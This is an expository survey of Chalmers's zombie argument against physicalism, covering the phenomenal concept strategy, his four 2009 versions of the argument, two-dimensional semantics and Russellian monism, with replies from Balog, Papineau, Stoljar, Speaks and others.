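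In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no version of the strategy can work. Let C be whatever fact about phenomenal concepts a physicalist proposes, for example that they are isolated, or that they use the experiences they refer to. C must explain our epistemic situation regarding consciousness, including what we know about our experiences but cannot deduce from P. C must also have a physical explanation, because otherwise the physicalist will have explained one gap by introducing another.

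Chalmers then asks whether P without C is conceivable. He lets the physicalist describe the concepts in C without mentioning experience, because otherwise zombies would lack them by definition.

If P without C is conceivable, someone could know all the physical facts and still wonder why people have these concepts, just as she could wonder why they have experiences. The physical facts would then not explain C in the way that facts about molecules explain why water is liquid. If P without C is not conceivable, the zombies we conceive of have the same special concepts we do. But we don't conceive of them as knowing what we know about consciousness, so these concepts cannot explain our knowledge.

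Chalmers also gives a more compact version, in which E says that someone is in our epistemic situation:

1. P without E is conceivable.
2. If so, then either P without C or C without E is conceivable.
3. If P without C is conceivable, P does not explain C.
4. If C without E is conceivable, C does not explain E.
5. Therefore either P does not explain C, or C does not explain E.

These steps link conceivability only to explanation, and most type-B materialists accept that link. None of the steps is a claim that zombies are possible. Step 2 relies on the logical principle that if a being with P but not E is conceivable, then such a being with C, such a being without C, or both must be conceivable too.

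Most of the dispute concerns step 1. For Chalmers, two beings share an epistemic situation if their corresponding beliefs match in truth, justification and whether they are substantial or trivial. The beliefs need not be about the same things. He supports step 1 with Zombie Mary, a zombie who leaves a black-and-white room and sees something red. She may gain abilities, such as sorting red things together, and she may be able to think "I am in this state now". But since there is nothing it is like to be her, she seems to have nothing further to learn, whereas Mary learns what seeing red is like.

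Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious only in the sense that their brains perform certain functions, and the other insists that there is more to it. If two humans had this argument, a type-B materialist and a dualist would both side with the second speaker, but he thinks the first speaker is right in the zombie world.

Chalmers sorts the accounts by which of the two demands they fail to meet. Loar's account might explain what Mary learns, but only by assuming that experiences present themselves directly to the person who has them, and Loar doesn't say how a brain state could do this. Hill and McLaughlin's independent faculties could have a physical explanation, and they may explain why nobody can infer truths about experience from truths about the brain. But a zombie's faculties would be equally independent, so their independence cannot explain what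 Mary knows and Zombie Mary does not. He makes the same objection to accounts on which phenomenal concepts work like "I" and "now".

For the quotational account, he suggests thinking like an engineer who builds a system that can embed one of its internal states in a representation and point to it as "that state". If the engineer replaced the state with another that did the same job, we would not expect the system to notice any difference. It could refer to the state but would not know what the state was like. The engineer could instead specify from the start that the embedded state is an experience. The system might then know what the state was like, but the account would have assumed consciousness without explaining it.

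### Whether zombies know as much as we do

Carruthers and Veillet reject step 1. They distinguish two ways of describing a phenomenal concept. The first is from the inside, as a concept like the one I am using now for this experience. We can conceive of zombies that have no such concept. The second is from the outside, as an isolated concept that a creature applies directly to its own perceptual states. Zombies have concepts that fit this second description, and Carruthers and Veillet argue that these put a zombie in the same epistemic situation as us.

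Carruthers and Veillet compare the zombie to an inhabitant of Putnam's Twin Earth. When people there say that water is refreshing, they are talking about XYZ, and they are as right about it as we are about H2O. Likewise, a zombie who says "I am conscious" would be talking about a state that plays the role in its mind that experience plays in ours. Carruthers and Veillet call such states "schmenomenal", a word they take from Chalmers. Zombie Mary would then learn as much as Mary does, but about schmenomenal states. The zombie would still be worse off than we are, because its states don't feel like anything.

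Chalmers had already considered this reply. He allows that we may be able to conceive of an unconscious duplicate with some substitute for experience that it knows about as well as we know about our experience. But he says that people who conceive of a zombie conceive of a being with no inner life at all, and so with nothing comparable to know about. Step 1 requires only that a duplicate with no inner life is conceivable.

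Carruthers and Veillet also argue from what Chalmers's zombie twin would think if he did philosophy. Because his concepts are isolated, he would find that he can conceive of a physical duplicate of himself that lacks "this", a zombie's zombie. He would also think that Mary learns something and that physics leaves something out. He has no experiences, so the isolation of his concepts must explain these thoughts. Our concepts are isolated in the same way and we reason as he does, so Carruthers and Veillet conclude that isolation also explains why we find zombies conceivable. The argument does not require the zombie's beliefs to be true, or even his concepts to refer to anything, just as a child's belief in Santa Claus can explain why he behaves well in December. Katalin Balog had used reasoning zombies in an earlier argument against the step from conceivability to possibility.

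This is a good explanation of why people say and infer what they do about zombies. Chalmers can accept much of it, since he grants that a physical account might explain why we hold these beliefs and why we cannot deduce them from physics. But he insists that the arguments against physicalism start from knowledge, such as Mary's knowledge of what red is like, not merely from belief. Carruthers and Veillet answer that he is now asking them to explain consciousness itself, when they meant only to explain why it seems to resist physical explanation.

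Even if they are right about that, it doesn't undermine CP, which applies no matter what makes something conceivable. The isolation of our concepts would explain why no reasoning rules out "P and not Q", but a defender of CP can accept this explanation and still conclude that there is a zombie world. A type-B materialist needs some reason to think that isolated concepts are an exception to CP.

### One fact under two descriptions

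Papineau accepts both sides of the dilemma. Phenomenal concepts use experiences, and we can think of experiences in either phenomenal or physical terms, so we can think of phenomenal concepts in both ways too. If we think of them in phenomenal terms, P without C is conceivable and there is a new gap. He explains this gap as he explained the old one, by saying that physical descriptions of our concepts seem to leave out the feelings those concepts use. Chalmers had objected that such explanations are either circular or endless, since we could next ask about the concepts we use to think about our concepts. Papineau replies that he is "happy to go on as long as" Chalmers is.

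If we think of phenomenal concepts in physical terms, zombies have them. Papineau doesn't mind this, because he thinks a physical duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious. On his view, a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable but impossible, and he sees no reason why a theory of our minds should fit it.

He finds a silicon duplicate harder to deal with. This creature would have chips in place of neurons but work just as we do, and a physicalist may hold that it is possible and would not be conscious. Its concepts would work like ours, so those concepts alone could not explain any special access we have to our experiences. Papineau accepts this and denies that we have special access. The silicon creature would be related to its own states exactly as we are to ours, and its philosophers could point out that we lack something they have.

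Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) concedes more to Chalmers. Like Papineau, she thinks that when someone applies a phenomenal concept to an experience they are having, the experience is part of the concept. The nerve cells we use to think about water don't affect what "water" means, but a concept of pain refers to pain because it contains a pain. She thinks this explains what Mary learns only if we describe it in phenomenal terms, because the explanation depends on there being something it is like to have the experience. She agrees that physics does not explain C when we describe C in those terms.

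But Balog argues that whether one fact explains another can depend on how we describe them. P explains C when C is described in physical terms, and C explains our epistemic situation when C is described in phenomenal terms. If both descriptions are of a single fact, that fact is physical and also gives us our special knowledge of experience. She claims only that nobody can rule this out a priori without assuming that a gap in explanation always indicates a gap in the world, which physicalists deny.

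Chalmers had also anticipated this response, and he called it the most reasonable one for a type-B materialist. He objects that the theory of concepts then adds nothing to the defense of physicalism. If the materialist already has a reason to deny that gaps in explanation indicate gaps in the world, she can apply it directly to consciousness. If she has no such reason, her opponent can use the new gap between P and C as a second argument. Balog answers that her theory supplies such a reason by showing how these gaps would arise in a purely physical world. Chalmers would say that this assumes a purely physical world could contain experiences for the concepts to use. Balog admits that her reply depends on an assumption, but says that his objection does too.

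Balog calls the result a stalemate, since each side can answer the other from its own starting point. She thinks this makes physicalism "a viable option" but gives dualists no reason to change their minds. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument* (2015) reviews the exchange and comes to the same conclusion, that Carruthers, Veillet and Balog successfully defend the strategy but the wider debate remains deadlocked. Philosophers have since continued to defend the strategy, usually by disputing Chalmers's claims about zombies' epistemic situation. They may say, for example, that a being must share all our mental states to share our epistemic situation, so we should expect zombies not to share it. But if those states include experiences, we can conceive of P without them, and the physicalist again has to explain the gap between P and experience.

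A type-B materialist can therefore hold her position consistently, but theories of phenomenal concepts have not given her an independent reason to reject CP. Balog suggests choosing between the two sides by comparing the simplicity and explanatory power of their whole theories. Physicalists can claim the better account of how experiences cause behaviour. Chalmers can claim the simpler account of possibility, because he needs only one set of worlds, while a believer in strong necessities needs a set of conceivable worlds and a smaller set of possible ones.

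## The four versions of the argument, 2009

If CP is true and zombies are conceivable, "P and not Q" is primarily possible. Physicalists deny only that it is secondarily possible, so the argument needs another step to refute physicalism. Chalmers's 2009 paper tries to state that step correctly. He sets out the argument four times, each time replacing or weakening a premise that a physicalist could reasonably reject. He does not number the versions, so this report calls them versions one to four, in the order he gives them.

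### How Chalmers divided the argument earlier

The four steps in *The Conscious Mind* go from the logical possibility of a world that matches ours physically but lacks our consciousness to the conclusion that facts about consciousness are further facts. They do not mention intensions. In his 1999 replies to critics, Chalmers explains that he wrote the steps for readers who did not know the distinction between conceptual and metaphysical possibility, so they do not really address type-B materialism. Hill and McLaughlin had attacked step 2 because they took "logically possible" to mean metaphysically possible, but Chalmers had meant something close to "conceivable". Type-B materialists accept that zombies or inverts are conceivable, and should instead reject the inference from conceivability to further facts.

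In his 1999 replies, Chalmers divides the argument into two parts. He first argues, against type-A materialists, that nobody could deduce the facts about consciousness from the physical facts by reasoning alone. He then argues, against type-B materialists, that the physical facts do not necessitate the facts about consciousness in some a posteriori way either. This second part has three stages. He explains Kripke's examples of a posteriori necessity with two intensions and a single set of worlds, then argues that necessities of this kind cannot save physicalism, and finally that there is no reason to believe in any other kind. According to Chalmers, his critics in that exchange disputed only the last stage.

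In the 2009 versions, Chalmers names the two kinds of possibility in the premises, which makes it easier to see what each physicalist has to deny.

### Version one: conceivable, so possible

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Premise 3 is the least controversial, because nearly everyone agrees that physicalism rules out a world with P but without Q. The premise holds only if Q is a positive truth or P includes the "that's all" clause. It also requires Q to be true. In a zombie world, "P and not Q" is true and therefore possible, yet physicalism may be true there too, since that world may contain nothing beyond the physical. Chalmers usually leaves the truth of Q unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it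 the first premise of an eight-step reconstruction and calls it an empirical observation, because we know from experience, not by reasoning, that someone is conscious. Only eliminative materialists, who think that the concept of phenomenal experience is confused or that nothing fits it, are likely to object to that premise.

The fault is in premise 2. If "conceivable" means primarily conceivable, "water is not H2O" is a counterexample to the principle behind that premise. If "conceivable" means secondarily conceivable, a physicalist can reject premise 1 instead.

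Chalmers still uses the short form when the details don't matter. In his reply to John Perry, his second premise is that zombies are possible if they are conceivable. He adds in brackets that "possible" may mean primarily possible, which turns version one into version two.

### Version two: conceivable, so primarily possible

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
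3. If "P and not Q" is primarily possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Premise 2 is now an instance of CP, and water is no longer a counterexample, because "water is not H2O" is primarily possible. The problem is now premise 3. If primary possibility were enough to refute a claim of this kind, chemists would have to give up the claim that water is H2O.

The physicalist can say that the world where the primary intension of "P and not Q" is true may have quite different ingredients from ours. Instead of mass and charge, it might contain "pseudo-mass" and "pseudo-charge", which are related to mass and charge roughly as XYZ is related to H2O. It might also lack what Chalmers calls "pseudophenomenal" properties, rather than experience itself. We could not infer from such a world whether real mass and charge necessitate real experience.

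In 1996, Chalmers relied on primary intensions throughout. This deals with the worry about pseudophenomenal properties but not the one about pseudo-mass, because a world is a physical duplicate of ours only if the secondary intension of P is true there. He thought then that the two intensions of P matched.

### Version three: matching intensions

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
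3. If "P and not Q" is primarily possible, it is secondarily possible.
4. If "P and not Q" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore physicalism is false.

Premise 3 would be false if it were about "water is not H2O" instead of "P and not Q", so it needs support from something specific to P and Q. If P's primary and secondary intensions are true at the same worlds, and so are Q's, then the two intensions of "P and not Q" also match. In that case, if "P and not Q" is primarily possible, it is secondarily possible.

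For Q, Chalmers relies on Kripke's point that whatever feels like pain is pain, which some philosophers dispute. For P, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that physical theory may specify exactly what it takes for something to be a quark, in which case no discovery about our world would change what "quark" applies to in other worlds.

Several commentators present something like version three as the whole argument. Mendonça and Telles de Menezes (2023), in *A Scrutiny of the Two-Dimensional Argument Against Physicalism*, give it in seven steps, which separate two things that CP combines. Someone who conceives of zombies has a scenario in mind, which so far is only an object of thought. A "bridging principle" then supplies a possible world that corresponds to the scenario. Since the intensions match, "P and not Q" is true of this world whether we consider it as actual or as counterfactual.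 Mendonça and Telles de Menezes say the argument fails without matching intensions, so they set aside the view that physics describes only structure. Version three does need matching intensions, but Chalmers inclines to that view of physics, and version four allows for it.

Polcyn (2011), in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism and Its Semantic Premise*, argues that matching intensions are as useful to a physicalist as to Chalmers. Suppose that the experience of seeing blue is identical to a certain brain state, and that this can only be known a posteriori. If the terms for both are rigid, the identity is secondarily necessary, and so is "if P then Q", where Q is the claim that someone is seeing blue. If the intensions of P and Q match, "if P then Q" is primarily necessary too. But we can still conceive of it being false, so CP fails.

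When the primary and secondary intensions match, whatever is primarily possible is also secondarily possible, and vice versa. Chalmers therefore infers from the primary possibility of zombies that experiences are not brain states, but a physicalist who starts from the claim that they are brain states can infer that zombies are not even primarily possible.

A defender of CP will object that the physicalist has merely assumed an identity that CP rules out. Polcyn replies that the case for CP also rests on an assumption, that a necessary truth can be a posteriori only if its primary intension is false at some world. Water and heat fit this rule, but physicalists who attribute the gap between P and Q to peculiarities of our concepts deny that experience must fit it too. So a physicalist can consistently accept premise 3 and reject premise 2, but this is no reason to think that premise 2 is false.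 *Does the Conceivability of Zombies Entail Their Possibility?* (2020) also argues that the step from conceivability to primary possibility fails, and concludes that type-B materialism is unthreatened.

### What "mass" picks out

Chalmers does not think version three succeeds, because a physicalist can reasonably deny that the intensions of P match. Physicists characterise mass by what it does. Bodies with mass resist acceleration and attract one another, which Chalmers calls the mass role. Charge also has a role, which involves obeying the laws of electromagnetism and being subject to certain patterns of attraction and repulsion.

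Let M be the property that plays the mass role in our world. Physicists can measure how strongly a body resists acceleration, but they learn from this only what M does. If a different property had turned out to play the role, people would have said that mass was that property. So the primary intension of "mass" plausibly picks out, at each world, whatever plays the mass role there.

The secondary intension plausibly picks out M at every world where M exists, because M plays the mass role in the actual world. If another property, N, plays that role at some other world, N is not mass, just as XYZ on Twin Earth is not water. Chalmers calls such a property "schmass", and he calls a substitute for charge "schmarge".

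Chalmers explains the difference by distinguishing two profiles of a world's physics. The structural profile is how the properties that play the various roles are distributed over space and time, together with the causal and lawful relations among them. The intrinsic profile is which properties these are. (In a later definition, which *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* quotes, Chalmers calls a property structural if structural concepts alone can fully characterise it.) As a rough comparison, chess players whose set is missing a rook can use a salt cellar instead, and the game keeps its structure as long as they move the salt cellar like a rook. The primary intension of P is true at any world with our structural profile. The secondary intension is true only at worlds that also have our intrinsic profile.

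One can resist this account of "mass" in at least two ways. "Mass" might work like "the inventor of bifocals" and apply at each world to whatever plays the mass role there. Chalmers said something similar about "electron" in 1996. Alternatively, M might be the only property that could play that role, so that no possible world has N in its place. Both views imply that the intensions of "mass" match. By 2009 Chalmers finds them less plausible than the view that "mass" has two different intensions. He also points out that the latter view gives the physicalist the best grounds for rejecting premise 3, so he assumes it and asks what follows.

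### A model with three worlds

The effect on the argument is easier to see in a model with only one physical role, the mass role, and two properties that might play it, M and N. Let P be the claim that mass is distributed in a certain way, and let Q be the claim that someone is conscious. The model contains the actual world and two others, w1 and w2, in which nobody is conscious. In w1, M is distributed exactly as it is in the actual world. In w2, N takes M's place throughout.

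| | Actual world | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property that plays the mass role | M | M | N |
| Is anyone conscious? | yes | no | no |
| P, primary intension | true | true | true |
| P, secondary intension | true | true | false |
| "P and not Q", primary intension | false | true | true |
| "P and not Q", secondary intension | false | true | false |

The table gives the truth values that the sentences have at w1 and w2 if those worlds are possible. The physicalist and the dualist disagree about whether they are possible.

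Someone who conceives of zombies imagines all the physics of our world, but she imagines M only as the property that plays the mass role. What she imagines therefore fits both w1 and w2, and she cannot tell by reflection which one she has in mind.

Only w1 would refute physicalism, because w2 contains no mass and so is not a physical duplicate of our world. Version one goes directly from the fact that a person can conceive of zombies to the possibility of w1, although she may have conceived only of w2. Version two starts more carefully, using CP to infer that at least one of the two worlds is possible, but it then treats either one as enough to refute physicalism.

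Version three adds the missing claim as premise 3, which says that if either world is possible, "P and not Q" is secondarily possible. In the table, the secondary intension of "P and not Q" is true only at w1, so "P and not Q" is secondarily possible only if w1 is possible. If "mass" applied to N at w2, both entries of "false" in the last column would change to "true", w2 would also be a physical duplicate of our world, and the possibility of either world would be enough. Premise 3 would also be true if N could not play the mass role, since w1 would then be the only candidate. If "mass" has two intensions and N could play the role, premise 3 is false only if w2 is possible and w1 is not.

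### Version four: the exception for Russellian monism

Chalmers reaches the same result without the model. Assume that the intensions of Q match, and suppose that premise 3 of version three is false:

1. "P and not Q" is primarily possible, so there is a world with our structural profile but without consciousness.
2. "P and not Q" is not secondarily possible, so there is no world with both our structural and our intrinsic profile but without consciousness.
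3. Therefore the structure of our physics does not guarantee consciousness, but the structure and the properties that fill it together do.

This is what Russellian monists believe. Chalmers therefore adds their view to the premise as an exception, and the exception carries over into the conclusion:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is primarily possible, it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
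4. If "P and not Q" is secondarily possible, physicalism is false.
5. Therefore physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Chalmers regards the proper conclusion of the argument as being that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. Both may be true, since Russellian monism is one way physicalism could be false if the hidden nature of matter does not count as physical. If it does count as physical, Russellian monism is a form of physicalism, though one that many physicalists would not want.

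Chalmers had discussed the exception long before 2009. In the 1996 book, he replied that it would only replace a dualism of physical and nonphysical properties with a dualism of "accessible" and "hidden" physical properties. God would still have more to do after making a world match ours in every respect that physics reveals. In a 1999 footnote about the exception, Chalmers doubted that the resulting view counts as materialism and said that it appealed to him more than to most materialists.

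When George Bealer raised the difficulty about physical terms as an objection in 2002, Chalmers replied online that he had never claimed to have an argument against Russellian monism, and that the formal statements of the zombie argument in his 2002 and 2003 papers made this clear. Version four therefore changes his stated conclusion more than his view. Allen and Cumpa also target this version, citing the 2010 book in which Chalmers reprinted it.

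### What each theory says about the three worlds

In the model, the first two premises of version four imply that w1 or w2 is possible. What follows depends on which.

If w1 and w2 are both possible, dualism is true. The possibility of w1 is enough to show this. If w1 is possible, M could be arranged just as it is and do everything it does without anyone being conscious, so consciousness is something over and above M and its arrangement. A dualist can therefore hold that w1 is possible and w2 is not, perhaps because only M could play the mass role.

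If w2 is possible and w1 is not, Russellian monism is true. Consciousness could be absent if another property took M's place, but not if M itself were arranged as it is here. On this view, someone who thinks she has conceived of a physical duplicate of our world that lacks consciousness has really conceived of w2.

A Russellian monist who accepts CP must say that a full understanding of M would show, by reasoning alone, that M in this arrangement guarantees consciousness. Otherwise, someone who knew what M is in itself, and not merely what it does, could still coherently conceive of w1, and CP would imply that w1 is possible. The review *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness* suggests that a conceivability argument might target monism this way, starting from the conditional that links the intrinsic properties of particles to Q.

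Russellian monism is not quite the only view on which w2 is possible and w1 is not. Sydney Shoemaker and others hold that the laws a property obeys are essential to it. Suppose it is a law that M, suitably arranged, gives rise to consciousness. A property that did not do so would not be M, so w1 would be impossible, but N might play the mass role without obeying this law. Consciousness would still be a separate property that M brings about, rather than something that M constitutes. Chalmers says in a note that this is at best a property dualism with necessary laws. Premise 3 of version four, read strictly, therefore leaves out a case. The conclusion still holds, because physicalism is false in that case too.

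If w1 and w2 are both conceivable but neither is possible, type-B materialism is true. The type-B materialist accepts premise 1 of version four and rejects premise 2. Since "if P then Q" is then true at every world in the model under its primary intension, but not a priori, she is committed to a strong necessity. (A type-A materialist denies that either world is conceivable on reflection, and so rejects premise 1.)

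The type-B materialist has to rule out more worlds than the Russellian monist does. The Russellian monist rules out only worlds where M is arranged as it is here but there is no consciousness, and can allow unconscious worlds where another property plays the mass role. The type-B materialist has to rule out those worlds too, whichever property that is. The special nature of M cannot explain why they are impossible, because M is absent from them.

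Mendonça and Telles de Menezes think that the burden is instead on Chalmers. When people conceive that water is not H2O, they can describe the world they conceive independently, as one with XYZ in its lakes, and it is plausible that such a world is possible. For zombies, the only description available is the original one, so they think Chalmers comes close to assuming that a zombie world is possible, which is what he needs to establish. Their objection fairly describes how much depends on CP, for which Chalmers argues separately. But the lack of an independent description is not itself evidence that a zombie world is impossible. "Water" needs a substitute because what it refers to depends on which liquid actually fills the lakes. If "conscious" does not depend on the actual world in this way, there is nothing to replace it with.

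### When the intensions match and when they differ

So far we have assumed that the intensions of Q match. Chalmers thinks they do, but he argues that a slightly reworded argument reaches the conclusion of version four even if they do not.

If "conscious" refers at every world to the brain process that underlies the feel of experience in ours, people in w1 count as conscious although they lack the feel. The secondary intension of "P and not Q" is then false at w1. As Polcyn states the repair, the primary intension of Q is the secondary intension of some other sentence, Q′, which in this example says that someone has a state with that feel. If w1 is possible, "P and not Q′" is secondarily possible, and physicalism is false because physics does not determine the feel.

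A physicalist could then be right about what the word "consciousness" refers to but wrong about the property by which we pick it out. Chalmers describes this as the view that phenomenal properties are physical but have nonphysical "modes of presentation", the properties through which we think of them. For this case he adds the "that's all" clause to P, and in a further variant he also adds truths about the thinker's place and time.

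Brian Loar had questioned whether a difference between two primary intensions implies a difference between two properties. In 1999, Chalmers answered that if the intensions differ, they pick out different things at some world, and a single property cannot pick out different things at the same world. This answer assumes that the world is possible, not merely conceivable, so a type-B materialist who has rejected CP can reject this answer too.

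The table below gives the conclusion in each case, assuming that "P and not Q" is conceivable and that CP is true.

| Intensions of P | Intensions of Q | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| match | match | Physicalism is false, as in version three. |
| differ | match | Physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true, as in version four. |
| match | differ | Physicalism is false, at least about the properties by which we pick out consciousness. |
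| differ | differ | Physicalism is false, at least about those properties, or a form of Russellian monism is true of them. |

The bottom row combines the two complications. Nobody in w1 or w2 has the feel of experience. If w1 is possible, physics does not guarantee the feel, and physicalism is false. If only w2 is possible, the structure of physics guarantees the feel only together with M. Russellian monism then holds for the feel, whatever "consciousness" refers to.

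Ned Block, Robert Stalnaker and Stephen Yablo have argued that the two intensions of words like "pain" differ. If Chalmers is right about the two lower rows, their objection alone cannot save physicalism, because it changes only which property the physical facts do not necessitate. Grover Maxwell's objection to Kripke, that the physical terms might conceal something, has more effect because it leads to a case in which the argument allows Russellian monism.

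## Russellian monism, the exception in the fourth version

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that physics describes how things relate to one another but not what they are in themselves. He later wrote that physicists can write equations for how something changes, but that "physics is silent" about what changes. Russellian monists believe that consciousness consists, at least partly, of the properties that physics leaves out. If they are right, the structure that physics describes does not guarantee consciousness by itself, which is why the fourth version makes an exception for their view.

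### What the view claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* breaks the view into three claims:

1. Physics describes only structure: the arrangement of things in space and time, and how it changes.
2. Further properties, which philosophers often call quiddities, underlie this structure.
3. Quiddities are relevant to consciousness. Many Russellian monists say that they constitute it, either alone or together with the structure.

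Some philosophers accept the first claim and reject the second, because they think physical things have only relations and dispositions. In such a world, each thing would consist only in its effects on the others, and Russell complained that things would then "merely be each others' washing". A dualist can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

Russellian monists hold that physics describes only structure, yet physicists can describe a ball's round shape, which seems to belong to the ball itself. Derk Pereboom, a leading defender of the view, answers that shape is only relatively intrinsic, because it consists in spatial relations among the ball's parts. Quiddities would be absolutely intrinsic, meaning they do not consist in relations at all.

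The idea is older than Russell. Leibniz made a similar objection to Descartes's theory that matter is only extension in space. In 1928, the British astronomer Arthur Eddington connected the idea with experience. He said that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings, but that each of us has a further insight into our own brain, where we find consciousness behind the readings. Grover Maxwell, defending the identity theory against Kripke, also denied that we learn from science what brain events are like.

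Russellian monists disagree about what quiddities are. Panpsychists think they are experiences, though perhaps nothing like ours, so that there may be something it is like to be an electron. Others think they are "protophenomenal", meaning that a single quiddity involves no experience, but many in the right arrangement constitute an experience.

The view is attractive partly because it lets experience have physical effects. A dualist who thinks every physical event has a physical cause struggles to explain how pain could make someone's hand move. On the Russellian view, the property that makes bodies resist acceleration may be an ingredient of pain, so pain could have effects without any change to the laws of physics.

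Robert Howell doubted in 2015 that quiddities contribute anything distinctive. In the three-world model, N replaces M at w2 and every body still moves as it does here. If such a swap is possible, Howell argued, quiddities are "just along for the causal ride". Some defenders reply that causes do not in general necessitate their effects, so M can have real effects here even if N could have had the same ones. Others deny that the swap is possible. If only M could play the mass role, however, w2 is impossible. A monist who accepts CP must then say that nobody can coherently conceive even of our structure without consciousness, unless a structure could exist with nothing filling it.

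### What someone who conceives of a zombie holds fixed

Someone who imagines her zombie twin doesn't try to keep its quiddities the same as her own, because she doesn't know what hers are. Chalmers therefore distinguishes two kinds of zombie. A structural zombie shares our physical structure, while a categorical zombie shares our quiddities as well. In the model, the people in w2 are structural zombies only, and the people in w1 are categorical zombies. Ordinary reflection supports the claim that structural zombies are conceivable, but it hardly bears on whether categorical zombies are.

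Daniel Stoljar had built a defence of physicalism on a similar distinction. Stoljar (2001), in *Two Conceptions of the Physical*, starts from four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Physicalism can be true only in its a priori form.
2. A priori physicalism is false.
3. The only alternative to physicalism is epiphenomenalism.
4. Epiphenomenalism is false.

A priori physicalism says that the physical truths necessitate the mental truths and entail them a priori. Claims 1 and 2 imply that physicalism is false, while claims 3 and 4 imply that it is true. Each claim has some support. For example, the conceivability of zombies supports claim 2, and the apparent effects of pain on behaviour support claim 4.

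Stoljar thinks "physical" has two meanings. On the theory-based conception, physical properties are those that physical theory describes. On the object-based conception, they are the properties that physical objects have, including whatever underlies the properties in the theory. Philosophers abbreviate these as t-physical and o-physical.

If "physical" means t-physical, claim 2 is plausible but claim 3 is not. Experience may go beyond physical theory and still have effects, because it may consist of the o-physical properties that do the causing. If "physical" means o-physical, claim 3 is plausible but claim 2 is not. Anything outside the full nature of physical objects would have nothing left to cause, but someone who understood that nature completely might be able to deduce the facts about experience. The conflict therefore disappears once "physical" has the same meaning throughout.

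Chalmers agrees that if P fully described the o-physical properties, "P and not Q" might be inconceivable. But he classifies Stoljar's position as Russellian monism, which the fourth version already includes as an exception.

Stoljar later argued that Chalmers's own account of space undermines the zombie argument. If "square" means roughly "whatever normally causes experiences of squareness", then a truth about a square object implies a truth about experience, and physics without experience would be contradictory. Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, replies that experience is at most part of what fixes the meaning of our everyday spatial words. One can also rewrite P so that each term refers to whatever actually plays a certain role within physics, without mentioning experience. The rewritten P still seems compatible with there being no consciousness.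 Chalmers now thinks the basic gap is between structure and experience, which explains why nonstructural properties might close it.

### Whether it is a form of physicalism

Russellian monists can describe the same world in three ways. They can include quiddities in the physical description and deny that zombies are conceivable. They can say that words like "mass" refer to quiddities through the roles they play, and accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are secondarily possible. Or they can use "mass" for the role alone and accept that zombies are possible. Chalmers thinks these choices differ only in terminology.

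He distinguishes narrow physicalism, which says that structural properties ground experience, from broad physicalism, which says that structural properties and quiddities together ground it. The zombie argument threatens only narrow physicalism, and he again thinks little depends on whether the broad view deserves the name "physicalism". Schroer, in *Two Challenges That Categorical Properties Pose to Physicalism*, considers the objection that quiddities cannot be physical because they are distinct from the causal powers that scientists describe. He thinks the right definition of "physical" can answer it.

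The scope of the exception depends on how "protophenomenal" is defined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many ordinary physicalists also believe that properties that are not experiences constitute experiences when suitably arranged. If all such properties counted as protophenomenal, the exception would cover the type-B materialists whom the argument is meant to refute. Chalmers therefore adds two conditions. Protophenomenal properties must not be structural, and truths about them, perhaps together with structural truths, must imply the truths about experience a priori. Type-B materialists deny that any properties meet these conditions.

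### Why necessary laws do not help the physicalist

Sydney Shoemaker's view that laws are essential to properties also makes w1 impossible. An ordinary physicalist might hope to use this view to escape the argument without saying anything about the hidden nature of matter.

But a necessary law can connect two distinct things. Even if positive and negative charges attract each other in every possible world where they exist, neither consists of the other. Likewise, a necessary law could connect M to consciousness without consciousness consisting of M. Physicalism implies that P necessitates Q, but a dualist who thinks the laws connecting them are necessary can accept that too. Russellian monists make the stronger claim that consciousness consists of quiddities in a certain arrangement.

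The ordinary physicalist also has to deny that w2 is possible, since she thinks the structure of physics guarantees consciousness. She therefore rejects premise 2 of version four and needs some other reason to think CP is false.

### Speaks's dilemma

Jeff Speaks uses the zombie argument against Russellian monism. Let I be the truths about the quiddities in a person's body, and Q a truth about her experience. A Russellian monist must hold that "if I, then Q" is necessary, and Speaks asks whether it is also a priori.

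If Q does not follow a priori from I, then on the monist's view "I and not Q" is conceivable but impossible. The words in I express what quiddities are in themselves, so their primary and secondary intensions presumably match, and the monist is committed to a strong necessity. She can then no longer use CP against the type-B materialist.

Now suppose that it is a priori, and that two different sets of quiddities, I1 and I2, guarantee two different experiences, Q1 and Q2. Speaks's reasoning is roughly this:

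1. "If I2, then Q2" is a priori, so "if not Q2, then not I2" is a priori as well.
2. A woman notices that she is having Q1, which rules out Q2.
3. She can therefore conclude, without any experiment, that she does not have I2.

Given a list of candidates that includes her own quiddities, she could cross off all the others in this way. But paying attention to a headache does not seem to tell anyone which quiddities the particles in her head have. (Speaks allows that this is less obvious if quiddities are themselves experiences.)

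The monist can answer that we lack the concepts needed to state I. Speaks finds this unattractive because, if these concepts require a special kind of experience, it is hard to say what kind. If they do not, an ideal reasoner could form them and then make the inference. He concludes that it would have to be impossible for anyone to have them, which he finds mysterious. He also thinks the monist now sounds like a type-C materialist, who says that zombies would stop being conceivable if we had a complete physics. Finally, he doubts that the intrinsic properties of quarks would imply experience, since we can already see that the known intrinsic properties of brains and molecules do not.

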